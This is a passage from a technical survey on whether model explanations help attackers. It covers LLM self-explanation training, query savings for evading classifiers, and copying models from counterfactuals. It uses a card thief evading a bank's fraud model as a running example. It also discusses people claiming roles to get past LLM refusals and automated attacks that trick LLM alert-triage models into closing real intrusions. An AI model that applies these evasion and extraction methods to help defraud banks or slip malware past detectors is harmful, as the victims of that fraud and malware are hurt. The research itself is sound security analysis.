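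In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared how well a model explains itself with how well another model explains it. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer attached, such as "Hint: B", and recorded how its answer changed without the hint. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict these results. The Qwen copy's predictions were exactly right 83.4% of the time, and Llama's 58.1%. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 8.9%, mostly because it almost never predicted that removing the hint would change its answer.

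This suggests that a trained model's self-explanation could be more useful to an attacker than a guess from the attacker's own model. But the explanations came from a copy of the model, and the model being explained stayed fixed. If a developer trains a model to explain itself, its decisions may shift during training, and its explanations could then describe decisions it no longer makes.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, investigated this problem, again using Qwen3-8B and questions with hints. Their method has four steps:

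1. Record the base model's answer with and without the hint, and write the correct explanation from the two answers. If it answers A with the hint and B without, the explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B.
2. Train the model to give these explanations, with a penalty for changing its ordinary answers.
3. Some answers change anyway, so record the trained model's answers and write a second set of correct explanations.
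4. Compare the explanations that the trained model gives with both sets.

The second step minimises this loss, where M is the model in training and M₀ the base model:

L(M) = E[−log p_M(e | q)] + λ · E[KL(p_M₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x))]

In the first term, q asks what would happen without the hint, and e is the correct explanation from the first step. This term is small when the model gives e a high probability. The second term is the penalty. For an ordinary question x with answer y, the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for each answer have moved from the base model's. λ sets the weight of the penalty and was 1 in the main experiments.

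Where the two sets disagreed, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time, even though it had seen only the explanations from the first step. The figure was 82% in a second task, where the model judged people's conduct in stories from Reddit, and 63% in a third, on refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations for the hint questions matched the old behaviour better than the new.

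A developer may not have to write new explanations every time a model changes. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues taught the model to answer nonsense questions without explanations of the answers. In 90.5% of cases, it still correctly explained how removing the hint would affect its answers to those questions. Explanations written for Llama 3.1 8B also worked for training Qwen3-8B, though less well. The untrained model scored only 14% to 18% across the three original tasks, even with examples in its prompt.

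Guo and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the explanations depended on the same internal processes as the decisions. At many places in the network, they copied some of a model's internal values from its run on one input into its run on another, then measured how much the model's answer and explanation changed. Patches that had a large effect on the answer usually had a large effect on the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 without the penalty in training. This is good evidence that the explanations draw on much of the same computation as the answers, although Guo and colleagues consider their account of the mechanism incomplete.

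The refusal task is the most relevant to security. The model received a request and a statement of the user's role, such as fiction writer or kindergarten teacher, and had to predict whether it would refuse without that statement. An attacker would like to know the answer, because people often claim a role to get past a refusal. But the model was weakest on this task, which is hard to train for because a model with strong safety training refuses almost every harmful request whatever role the user claims. The correct explanation is therefore almost always that it would still refuse, and the model can learn to repeat this without learning anything about itself. The model also only has to assess a change that someone else has suggested, whereas to give a counterfactual explanation it would have to find one itself. Guo and colleagues trained each model on one kind of change, and leave open whether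 broader training would generalise in the same way.

In *Introspective Coupling*, the model answers a direct question about one change. In an ordinary explanation, a model has to mention what mattered without being asked about it. To teach this, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether the model's decision changed. For example, a model might decide that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report in order to be helpful, but change its answer if Jordan "secretly" stayed late. The model earned a reward if its explanation mentioned an inserted word that had changed the decision, or left out one that hadn't.

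Cheah and colleagues also tried ordinary training on correct yes-or-no answers about whether an inserted word had affected the decision. This taught two models with 8 billion parameters to detect influential words, but the models still didn't mention those words in their explanations. Reinforcement learning taught them to do so. The correlation between a word's influence and its appearance in the explanation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The skill carried over to new datasets but only weakly, if at all, to other kinds of insertion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Cheah and colleagues also warn that they identified the influential words before training began, so some of the gain may have come from the models' decisions drifting towards the old labels. *Introspective Coupling* avoids this problem by using fresh labels.

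Training can also improve counterfactual edits directly. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) removed words one at a time to find the one that contributed most to each decision, then replaced it with a word that suited the opposite decision. They trained two older models on these edits. After training, the larger model's one-word edits reversed its own judgement of a text's sentiment 60% of the time, up from 30%, but its success fell from 24% to 19% when the task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Training on one style of explanation also tended to improve others, so a developer who trains a model only to list the important words may improve its counterfactuals too.

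### What an unreliable explanation is worth to an attacker

An explainer that is wrong most of the time can still be very useful to someone who can test its proposals. If each proposal has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n proposals works is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With the 36.3% average validity from the income data, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 1 − 0.637⁵, or about 90%. For individual models, it ranges from about 42% for DeepSeek-R1 70B to more than 99% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Honest people benefit much less from extra tries, because someone who spends a year paying off a debt in response to a false explanation can't quickly test four more.

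The calculation is reasonable for a thief who has five cards and five different blocked purchases, and needs only one to succeed. It is too optimistic for five attempts at the same purchase, because some inputs lie much further from the boundary than others, and small edits tend to succeed only when the input was already close. In the extreme case, the model's proposals would always work for 36% of purchases and never for the rest, so five attempts would still have only a 36% chance of success. The real chance for five attempts at one purchase is probably between 36% and 90%. Resubmitting a failed edit in different words is unlikely to help, because 91.4% of Llama's failed edits failed in all 50 wordings.

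A thief who understands how these models fail could do better by treating the explanation as a hint. If the small changes a model suggests are usually too small to change its decision, a thief who fails at a suggested price of £600 can try £550 and then £500. Each failure still adds a blocked payment to the card's record.

The thief could instead ask for any change that would work, since about 97% of the answers to that question were valid. But the answer might be that the bank would have approved a £15 book delivered to the cardholder's home at noon, which is true but doesn't help a thief who wants a console. The size of the change matters less when the attacker can lie about the feature. A loan applicant with a false payslip can claim £90,000 as easily as £45,000, so an explanation that greatly overstates the necessary income may still help them get the loan.

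Even a small edit can defeat the attacker's purpose. Suppose a model that filters film reviews blocks a damning one and truthfully says it would have allowed the review with "great" in place of "terrible". With that edit, the reviewer would be praising the film. Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models' edits fell more often on the words that people had marked as evidence, with a correlation of 0.78 between model size and this overlap. Changing those words usually changes what the text means. An attacker wants a word that affects the model's decision but not the message, and a faithful explanation can supply one only if the decision depends on such a word.

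## How much an explanation shortens the search for a successful evasion

Even if a service answers only "approved" or "blocked", an outsider can keep submitting altered inputs until it approves one. Premise 4 holds for a single evasion if an explanation makes this search much shorter. In the best-measured case, a map of the pixels that influenced an image classifier's decision cut the number of queries to about a tenth. Other kinds of map barely helped, and there is much less evidence about written explanations.

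### A fair comparison

Premise 4 is about marginal leakage, the extra success that an explanation gives an attacker. Oksuz and colleagues write it as:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M measures the success of attack A, for instance as the share of fraudulent payments that get through. The attacker sees the model's output o, has prior knowledge K and may make Q queries. The explanation e appears only in the first term, and everything else must be the same in both. If a thief gets 12% of payments approved with explanations and 9% without, the marginal leakage is 3 percentage points. One can also hold the success rate fixed and compare the number of queries needed. Oksuz and colleagues apply the formula to attacks that copy models or uncover private data, but it works equally well for evasion.

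Many studies don't meet this standard because they introduce a better search method or a stronger attack model along with the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues give the example of an attack by Liu and colleagues that guesses whether a picture was in a model's training data. The attack uses explanations to choose which parts of the picture to alter, and it did much better than older attacks. But a version that chose the parts without explanations also did much better, so some of the improvement came from the new procedure.

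In other studies, every attack has full access to the model. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) compares an older attack with one guided by SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a model's output among the input's features. The attack in *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) evaded a malware detector 94% of the time on a larger dataset and nearly 100% on a smaller one. Someone with full access to a model can compute any explanation they like, so these results are weak evidence of how much a company would help attackers by releasing one.

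Counting a customer's queries can also understate how much information the customer receives. According to *EnsembleSHAP* (2026), SHAP-style explanations and LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around one input, may need 1,000 queries to explain a single decision. If the service computes the explanation, it runs those queries itself and the customer makes only one request. A company that limits each customer to 100 queries would then provide, in one answer, an explanation that the customer would need ten times that many queries to compute.

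### What each kind of answer reveals

The bank in the console example could respond to the thief in several ways:

| Answer | What the thief learns | What the thief still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| "Blocked" | The model rejects this payment | Which details to change, and by how much |
| "Blocked, risk score 81 out of 100" | How far the payment is from approval, and after another try, whether the change helped | The same, but failed attempts now show progress |
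| "Blocked, mainly because of the price and the new address" | Which details matter most | How much to change them, and whether that would be enough |
| "It would have gone through at £499" | A payment that the model approves | Nothing, if the statement is true and £499 is worth stealing |

A yes-or-no answer reveals the least, but a patient attacker can do a lot with it. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, studied attackers who see nothing else. They start from the input that the attacker would most like to use, such as an unaltered spam message, and define the minimal adversarial cost as the cost of the cheapest change that gets past the classifier:

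MAC(f, A) = inf A(x), over all x that f classifies as normal

Here A(x) measures how much worse x is for the attacker than the preferred input. A minimal counterfactual explanation directly contains the successful evasion with the lowest A(x) if the explainer's distance measure matches A. Often the two differ. For example, A(x) would be infinite for the thief if x required delivery to the cardholder's home.

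When only one number can change, the halving search from the first section takes ⌈log₂(G/η)⌉ queries, where G is the width of the range, η is the acceptable error and the brackets mean rounding up. Doubling G adds only one query, so if a £640 payment needs ten queries, a £1,280 payment would need eleven.

Searching over several features takes longer, but not always impractically long. Nelson and colleagues studied classifiers for which one of the two categories forms a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. These include all linear models and some systems that flag unusual activity. If the attacker wants to minimize a weighted sum of the changes to the features, the number of queries needed to get close to the minimum grows only polynomially with the number of features. The attacker doesn't have to map the whole boundary, which can take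 exponentially many queries.

Premise 4 is therefore weak for simple models that answer unlimited queries. But the proof assumes the attacker knows which features the model uses, can submit any combination of them and already has one input the model approves. It also assumes the model doesn't change during the search. Nelson and colleagues deliberately ignore the attacker's need to avoid notice. A thief doesn't know which features the bank's fraud model uses and can't keep trying payments without attracting attention, so an explanation could shorten the thief's search far more than the proof suggests.

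A list of important features can show an attacker what to change, but the list may be wrong. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, proved that one version of SHAP can give credit to features that the model never uses. If a malware detector relies on one feature and four others carry the same information, the feature that matters gets only a fifth of the credit it should. An attacker who alters only one of the other four does not change the detector's output. The same list would mislead an engineer trying to fix the detector.

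### Importance maps for image classifiers

Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) reported the tenfold saving in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*. They attacked ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, using 100 pictures it had classified correctly. The attacker saw either the model's scores or only its top label, with or without a map showing how important each part of the picture was.

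The map helps because many importance maps are computed from the gradient, which these attacks follow. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how much a small change to each pixel value would change the model's score. An outsider can't see it but can estimate it by making random changes to the picture and averaging their effects. A picture of the usual size for this model has about 150,000 pixel values, so almost every random change points in a nearly useless direction, and a good estimate takes a huge number of queries. A map computed from the gradient gives the attacker a strong hint about the right direction.

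Quan and colleagues derived two expressions for the error in the estimate when the attacker mixes the map into the random changes:

Variance = (1/B) · [λ²(n + 1)‖∇f‖² + 4λ(1 − λ)(∇f · e)²]

Bias = (1 − λ)² · ‖∇f‖² · (1 − cos²θ)

The variance is how much the estimate would scatter if the attacker repeated the process. The bias is the squared error that would remain no matter how many queries the attacker made. Here ∇f is the true gradient, ‖∇f‖ is its length, n is the number of pixel values, and B is the number of random changes. The map e has length 1 and makes an angle θ with the gradient. The attacker sets λ to 1 to ignore the map, or to 0 to rely on it completely.

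At λ = 1 there is no bias, but the variance is (n + 1)‖∇f‖²/B. Reducing the variance to the gradient's squared length takes about 150,000 random changes. At λ = 0 there is no variance, and the error depends only on how well the map lines up with the gradient. A perfectly aligned map leaves no error, but if cos θ is 0.5, the error is three quarters of the gradient's squared length, and extra queries don't reduce it.

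The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the attacker saw only the label. The attacker started from a picture in the wrong category and had to bring it close enough to the original that people wouldn't notice the difference. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the picture, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference picture to the picture being explained.

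| Queries | No map | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% | 23.8% |
| 4,000 | 5.1% | 98.3% | 96.6% | 57.6% |
| 8,000 | 18.6% | 100% | 98.3% | 76.3% |

Quan and colleagues estimate that all three maps reduce the number of queries needed about tenfold, whether the attacker sees labels or scores. The results with scores also show how bias in a map can limit an attack. After 1,000 queries, the success rate was 6.7% without a map and 76.7% with the raw gradient map. With the SmoothGrad map, it was 26.7% after both 1,000 and 8,000 queries, while the attack without a map had reached 20% by 8,000.

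The tenfold figure comes from these experiments. The variance formula predicts a much smaller saving. Quan and colleagues set λ to 0.9, which lowers the variance by only about 19% and should save about a fifth of the queries. But the formula assumes random changes hundreds of times longer than the map. If the experiments used shorter ones, the map would have had much more influence, which may explain the larger saving.

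The other maps, which showed how strongly each pixel mattered but not whether to make it brighter or darker, were less useful. They shortened the search three- to fivefold when the attacker could see scores, and about twofold when it could see only labels. After 1,000 label-only queries, they hadn't raised the success rate. The missing direction probably matters less in a fraud explanation, since a thief who hears that the price counted against a payment will guess that the price should be lower.

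Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of a picture, and Guided Backprop, a modified gradient, made the attack less effective when the attacker used them directly, because they pointed in the wrong direction. LIME made little difference. An attacker who trained a separate model to imitate the classifier's Grad-CAM or Guided Backprop maps could still shorten the search two- to threefold, if scores were available. Oksuz and colleagues describe a similar failure in AUTOLYCUS, an attack that tries to copy models. Pixel-by-pixel LIME and SHAP explanations weren't informative enough to improve the attack on images.

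The main comparison is a fairly clean measure of marginal leakage, since the classifier, the definition of success and the number of queries stayed the same. But the baseline depends on the attacker's knowledge and methods. An existing attack that had no map but used hints from five other image models succeeded 39.0% of the time after 8,000 label-only queries, about twice the rate of the basic attack. Researchers have also kept working on label-only searches, as in *GuidedRay* (2026). An attacker today may need fewer queries than the 2022 baseline, and a map could reduce that number by less.

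The tenfold figure is a poor guide to loans and card payments. None of these experiments used written explanations, and a gradient map of a photograph contains about 150,000 numbers, while the sentence about £499 contains one. Payments also have far fewer features than pictures. With 20 features, the variance formula shows that 21 random changes give the accuracy that took about 150,000 with a photograph, so a map would save far fewer changes.

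Research on security classifiers offers some indirect evidence that explanations shorten the search. According to the survey by Oksuz and colleagues, Kuppa and Le-Khac used counterfactuals to copy cybersecurity models, both neural networks and gradient-boosted trees (models that combine many small decision trees). Copies trained with counterfactuals were better than copies trained on predictions alone. A better copy should make it easier to find inputs that get past the original, but the copy's accuracy doesn't measure how many inputs do so.

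### Whether the help carries over to other inputs

A valid counterfactual ends the search for one input, but a thief may have several stolen cards and several things to buy. If the bank treats the other cards the same way, the £499 purchase will work with them too. The thief may learn nothing from the counterfactual about buying train tickets in the afternoon, because the boundary could differ for those payments.

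*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of carry-over with people instead of attack programs. Participants edited hotel reviews to change a model's judgement of whether each one was genuine or fake. They had three minutes per review and could watch the model's confidence change as they typed. Some also saw highlighting on the words that most influenced the model's judgement. After every two reviews, everyone edited a third without highlighting. Participants weren't allowed to change the experience a review described, so a successful edit kept the reviewer's message, as premise 3 requires.

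For a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, highlighting raised the share of reviews whose classification people managed to reverse from 8.2% to 36.7%. Each group had only about 25 people, so the second figure is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 25% to 49%. Having seen the highlighting gave people almost no help in reversing the classification of new reviews shown without it. Those who had seen it succeeded on 16.0% of these reviews, compared with 15.0% for those who had never seen it, though they lowered the model's confidence slightly more, by 8.9 points compared with 5.9.

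The results were different for BERT, an early language model. LIME highlighting didn't help people even while they could see it, but highlighted words together with a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each category did. People shown both reversed 40.6% of the classifications, compared with 15.0% for people who had no explanation. On new reviews, without the list, they reversed 31.6%, compared with 12.4%.

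A general description of how a model decides seems to be much more useful for other cases than an explanation of one decision. A counterfactual may be general or specific. "This payment would have gone through at £499" suggests a rule about payments under £500, which a thief can try on later payments. Learning that one review would have passed as genuine without the word "husband" helps less with a review that doesn't contain the word.

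To make their list, Arora and colleagues collected BERT's predictions for 13,700 reviews, trained a simple model to imitate them and took the words with the largest weights. This didn't require looking inside BERT, so an outsider could do the same by making that many queries. Releasing the list would therefore save a patient attacker time but wouldn't reveal anything they couldn't learn from BERT's decisions alone. It would help an attacker who can make only a few queries much more.

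### When a tenfold saving matters

Suppose a service closes an account after 100 queries, and an explanation cuts every search to a tenth of its length. An attacker who would need 50 queries without the explanation succeeds either way, though five queries attract less attention than 50. An attacker who would need 600 now needs only 60, so the attack becomes possible. An attacker who would need 20,000 still needs 2,000 and fails.

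In general, when the limit is Q queries and an explanation shortens the search by a factor of s, the explanation decides the outcome only if the unaided search needs N queries, where:

Q < N ≤ s · Q

With the numbers above, that means searches of 101 to 1,000 queries. The image experiments show how much the limit matters. At a limit of 1,000 label-only queries, a gradient map raised the success rate from 1.7% to 61.0%. At a limit of 100, a map that made the search exactly ten times shorter would give the attacker a 1.7% chance of success, the same as an unaided attacker with 1,000 queries.

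If a service allows 100 queries per account, an attacker who can open ten accounts and pool the answers gets 1,000 queries, even if the model never explains its answers. The limit therefore protects the service only if the service can recognise the same person behind several accounts. If it can't, withholding explanations makes less difference.

This calculation doesn't apply to a finished counterfactual, which replaces the search instead of shortening it. If the counterfactual is valid, the attacker needs one query to get it and one to use it, whether the unaided search would have taken 50 queries or 20,000. For an attacker limited to 100 queries when the unaided search takes 20,000, a language model's counterfactuals could be more useful than an importance map even if only a third of them work.

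Some models can be fooled in so few attempts that an explanation would hardly help an attacker, even if it cut the number tenfold. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested language models that sort security alerts and close the ones they consider harmless. One of them wrongly closed 19 of 46 real attacks before anybody tried to deceive it. An automated attacker that saw only the model's verdicts got 22% of the remaining cases closed on the first try and 56% within eight.

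## How explanations let an outsider copy a model

A thief who has copied the bank's fraud model can use the copy to find payments that would get through, without sending any to the bank. Exact counterfactual explanations make simple models much easier to copy, and a single explanation can sometimes reveal the whole decision rule. For these models, the evidence strongly supports premise 4, that an attacker could not learn as much as easily from bare decisions. The premise looks weak when the explanations are lists of important features, at least on tabular data, and there is little direct evidence about language models.

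### What an attacker gains from a copy

A thief with a copy of the model on a laptop can try thousands of combinations of price, hour and address without being slowed by query limits or frozen cards. The copy also works for every payment, whereas the counterfactual for one blocked console purchase may not help the thief buy train tickets.

*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) distinguishes two reasons for copying a model. Some attackers want a free substitute for a paid service, so they need the copy to be accurate. Others want to study the original before attacking it, so they need high fidelity, meaning that the copy agrees with the original on a large share of inputs, including those the original gets wrong.

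Fidelity is an imperfect measure of how much a copy helps an attacker, however. If a bank approves 98% of payments, a copy that approves everything has a fidelity of 98% but is useless to a thief. A good copy's remaining errors also tend to lie near the decision boundary, where a thief will end up when looking for the most expensive purchase the bank would approve. The thief can allow for these errors by choosing a somewhat cheaper purchase.

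Copies of a model also have honest uses. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that people could pool what they know about a lender to estimate their chances of approval before applying for a credit card, since each application can lower their credit score.

### How one explanation can reveal the whole rule

The made-up lender from earlier approves an application when 3a + 4b is at least 10, where a is income and b is savings, both in tens of thousands of pounds. The attacker knows that the lender uses a weighted sum of these two features, but not the weights or the threshold.

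The attacker applies with an income of £10,000 and savings of £10,000, which is the point (1, 1). The score is 7, so the lender refuses. It explains the refusal by giving the closest application it would have approved, measured by straight-line distance.

The shortest route from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle. For this boundary, that is the direction of the weights, (3, 4), so the change must be t · (3, 4) for some number t. It must raise the score by 3, and each unit of t raises the score by 3² + 4² = 25, so t is 3/25, or 0.12. The change is (0.36, 0.48), and the counterfactual is (1.36, 1.48), an income of £13,600 and savings of £14,800.

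The attacker can work backwards from this answer:

1. Subtract the original application from the counterfactual, which gives (0.36, 0.48).
2. Simplify the ratio 0.36 : 0.48 to 3 : 4. These are the weights, up to a common factor that doesn't affect any decision.
3. Calculate 3 × 1.36 + 4 × 1.48, which is 10. The counterfactual lies on the boundary, so this is the threshold.

The attacker can now work out what the lender would decide about any possible applicant without asking the lender. For example, someone with an income of £5,000 and savings of £20,000 would need another £1,250 in savings to be approved.

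Now suppose the lender measures distance as the sum of the changes. Raising savings alone takes a change of 0.75, raising income alone takes 1, and any mixture falls in between. The counterfactual is therefore (1, 1.75), or savings of £17,500 with income unchanged.

This answer reveals much less. The attacker learns one point on the boundary, and learns that savings count at least as much as income. Many rules fit those facts:

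r · a + b ≥ r + 1.75, for any r from −1 to 1

The true rule has r = 0.75. If r were 0, income wouldn't matter, and the lender would refuse someone with an income of £30,000 and savings of £5,000. If r were 1, income would count as much as savings, and the lender would approve that person.

A second explanation can give the attacker a second point, which is enough to draw the line. For example, an application at (2, 0) gets the counterfactual (2, 1). But the attacker has to choose the second application well, because one at (1, 0) would get the counterfactual (1, 1.75) again and add no information.

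### The choice of distance measure

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of these results for linear models, whose decisions depend on a weighted sum of the features. With straight-line distance, or any other differentiable measure, one exact counterfactual reveals the boundary, however many features there are. With the sum of changes, the attacker may need p + 1 counterfactuals for p features. The first shows the direction in which this lender's counterfactuals move, which the attacker uses to choose p more applications that won't produce redundant points.

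Premise 4 requires a comparison with decisions given without explanations. An attacker who sees only approvals and refusals can run the halving search on each feature in turn. Locating the boundary to within £100 in a £100,000 range takes ten queries per feature. The table compares the number of queries needed, assuming that a large enough change in any one feature would reverse the decision.

| What the lender returns | Queries for 2 features | Queries for 20 features |
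|---|---|---|
| Decision only (approximate copy) | 20 | 200 |
| Closest counterfactual by sum of changes | up to 3 | up to 21 |
| Closest counterfactual by straight-line distance | 1 | 1 |

The sum of changes also has a security advantage, because a loan applicant can easily submit one application but can't plausibly submit 200. Linear models are the easiest to explain and among the easiest to copy, and they matter in practice despite their simplicity. Otto and colleagues note that banks often use them because financial rules emphasise explainability.

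A lender could instead give a robust counterfactual, which would still get approval after any further change up to a chosen size ρ. With straight-line distance and ρ = 0.1, the counterfactual in the example moves from (1.36, 1.48) to (1.42, 1.56), where the score is 10.5. The direction of the suggested change still reveals the ratio of the weights. An attacker who knows ρ can subtract 0.1 × √(3² + 4²) = 0.5 from the score to recover the threshold of 10.

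Otto and colleagues found that robust counterfactuals double the number of queries, because the attacker also needs the decision on each original application to know whether to add or subtract. This is little protection, since a lender tells every applicant the decision anyway. Keeping ρ secret would help more, but not much. In the example, the attacker could locate the boundary to within £100 with seven more decisions, by searching along the line between the original application and the robust counterfactual.

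These proofs assume exact answers, features that can take any value, and no restrictions on which features may change. If the lender never suggests a change in age, one explanation can't reveal how much weight age has.

### Copying neural networks

A neural network's boundary can curve, so one explanation doesn't reveal it, but sufficiently detailed explanations can still greatly reduce the number of queries needed to copy the model. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments in which Milli and colleagues compared gradients with labels alone on image classifiers. In the lender example, the gradient of the score is (3, 4), which are the model's weights. For a network that recognised handwritten digits, ten gradient queries produced a copy with 95% accuracy, whereas an attacker with only labels needed 1,000 queries. For two larger image networks, reaching a lower accuracy took roughly a tenth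 as many queries with gradients as with labels.

In another study in the survey, Yan and colleagues trained some copies on predictions alone and others on predictions plus maps of important pixels, keeping the rest of the design closely matched. The maps raised the copies' accuracy by 1.25 points for handwritten digits, 1.53 points for pictures of clothing, and 9.25 and 7.45 points for two collections of colour photographs. These gains are modest, but they show how much extra information the explanations leak more cleanly than most comparisons in this field.

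Aïvodji and colleagues were the first to test copying with counterfactuals. They trained small neural networks on three datasets about people, including the Adult income data. For each input, the attacker received the network's decision and a counterfactual, then trained a copy on both. The results for Adult depended on what the attacker knew about the people in the data:

| The attacker's knowledge | Queries | Fidelity |
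|---|---|---|
| A sample of similar people | 1,000 | 94–95% |
| How common each value of each feature is | 1,000 | about 93% |
| Nothing about the data | 1,000 | 84–86% |
| A sample of similar people, but no counterfactuals | 8,059 | 81% |

The 93% result is good evidence that copying works, but the last row's comparison with labels probably exaggerates how much the counterfactuals helped. The copy trained on labels may have learned almost nothing. It predicted people's real incomes with 76.06% accuracy, which it could have done by giving everyone the same answer, since about 76% of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less. If it did, 81% is the fidelity of a useless copy, and a better-trained one would have narrowed the gap. The attacker who knew nothing about the data also beat 81% by less than five points.

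The attack would be hard to detect because its queries don't depend on earlier answers. An attacker could send them all at once or divide them among many accounts, each of which would look like an ordinary customer's. Returning several different counterfactuals for each input gives customers more options, but it also raised the copy's fidelity.

### Explanations from both sides of the boundary

The simplest way to train a copy is to treat each counterfactual as another approved example. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) showed that this can put the copy's boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the attacker knows that the bank blocked £640 and would have approved £499. A copy trained on these two examples tends to put its boundary about halfway between them, at about £570, although the true boundary is just above £499. An attacker who trusted the copy might try £550 and be blocked.

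Wang and colleagues solve this by asking for the counterfactual of the counterfactual. If £499 is approved, the smallest change that would get it blocked is raising it to £500. Training the copy on both amounts forces its boundary into the right place. For a linear model, one such pair is enough for a perfect copy. Even if both points lie slightly away from the boundary, their midpoint lies on it.

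Wang and colleagues tested the method on two artificial datasets and three real ones, averaging 100 runs per dataset. Copies trained with counterfactuals agreed with the original more often than copies trained on labels alone, and pairs from both sides of the decision boundary worked best when queries were scarce. The differences shrank as queries increased, because enough labels will train a good copy on their own.

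Most services explain only unfavourable decisions. A bank, for example, has little reason to tell customers how an approved payment could have been blocked. Dissanayake and Dutta therefore designed an attack that needs only counterfactuals for refusals. It trains the copy to score each counterfactual near 0.5, or roughly undecided, instead of confidently approving it. Across four datasets, copies made with 400 queries had an average fidelity on real data of 94% to 99%, up from 89% to 92% with the older method. Withholding explanations of approvals is thus a weak defence against copying, at least for networks as small as these, which had only 30 units in their hidden layers.

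Dissanayake and Dutta also compared kinds of counterfactuals on HELOC, a dataset about whether people repay loans secured on their homes. The table shows how often their copies agreed with the original model on real applicants.

| Kind of counterfactual | 100 queries | 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Closest by straight-line distance | 95% | 96% |
| Closest by sum of changes | 95% | 96% |
| Changes only to features that people can change | 94% | 95% |
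| Robust | 92% | 95% |
| Realistic (C-CHVAE) | 80% | 82% |

Using the sum of changes to choose counterfactuals gave no protection here, although it makes a large difference in the theory of linear models. HELOC has 23 features, so an attacker copying a linear model would need at most 24 of these counterfactuals. With 100, the choice probably no longer matters. C-CHVAE reduced fidelity the most, probably because its counterfactuals often lie well inside the approved region and reveal less about where that region begins. Even so, in tests on random inputs instead of real applicants, the older attack reached 90% fidelity with 100 C-CHVAE counterfactuals.

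### Lists of important features

A list of important features gives no point on the boundary, so it should help a copier less than an explanation that does. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CUTPURSE* by analysing the components of AUTOLYCUS, an attack that uses LIME or SHAP explanations to choose its next queries. AUTOLYCUS changes the features that an explanation ranks highest. If the explanation comes from LIME, the attack also uses the ranges in it, such as "income between £24,000 and £31,000", to choose new values.

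Across six tabular datasets and five types of model, choosing features by rank worked no better overall than choosing them at random. Using the ranges raised fidelity by up to 41 percentage points on features that can take any value. But LIME's default ranges are quartiles, which divide the data supplied to the explainer into four equal groups, so they describe the customers rather than the model. An attacker with similar data can calculate nearly the same ranges, and when Magara and colleagues did this, the copies improved by about as much.

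They then built an attack that uses no explanations. It searches more widely than AUTOLYCUS and looks for the boundary between pairs of inputs that get different decisions. On continuous features, its fidelity was 7.0 points higher than AUTOLYCUS's with full LIME explanations, and 16.3 points higher than AUTOLYCUS's when the service withheld the ranges. Some of this advantage comes from the better search, so swapping the ranges is the fairer test of what the explanation adds. In that test, it added almost nothing. The result applies to attackers who have realistic data, can see the model's probabilities and know what type of model they are copying.

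### Exact copies of decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of thresholds, such as whether the price is above £499. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, devised an attack that copies a tree perfectly:

1. Start with a box containing every possible input, and submit the input at its centre.
2. Ask for the closest input inside the box that gets a different decision.
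3. If there is one, the features that changed show where the tree has a threshold. Cut the box at that threshold and repeat the process with each part.
4. If there isn't one, every input in the box gets the same decision, and the attacker can move on.

In the paper's example, two features range from 0 to 1. The first query is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), so the tree must have a threshold at 0.4 for the second feature. Once the attacker has finished every box, the copy matches the original on every possible input, and the attacker knows this.

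The number of boxes can grow quickly. Four features with nine thresholds each could divide the inputs into 10⁴ boxes, which would take the attack about 20,000 queries. Real trees usually produce fewer boxes. In the experiments, the attack needed far fewer queries than PathFinding, an older exact method, even though PathFinding uses information about which branch of the tree each input reaches. The attack also copied random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, and the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest.

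However, the attack works only if the attacker can ask for the closest approved application within chosen limits, such as an income between £20,000 and £30,000 and at most two loans, and get an exact answer. Magara and colleagues say that deployed services rarely allow this. A bank that gives each customer one explanation of one blocked payment doesn't allow such queries.

### Why complicated boundaries cost more

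Dissanayake and Dutta worked out how a copy's error falls as explanations accumulate. Each exact counterfactual shows the position and slope of the boundary at one point, and so gives a flat surface that touches it there. An attacker can enclose the approved region with these surfaces, much as straight cuts can approximate a circle. If the approved region is convex and has a smooth boundary, the expected share of random inputs on which the copy is wrong shrinks roughly in proportion to:

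n^(−2/(d − 1))

Here n is the number of explanations and d is the number of features. With three features, halving the error takes twice as many explanations. With 11 features it takes 32 times as many, and with 21 features it takes 1,024 times as many. The formula applies when n is already large, and in the researchers' simulations the error fell faster than it predicts. Still, it shows why results for two or three features are a poor guide to models with hundreds.

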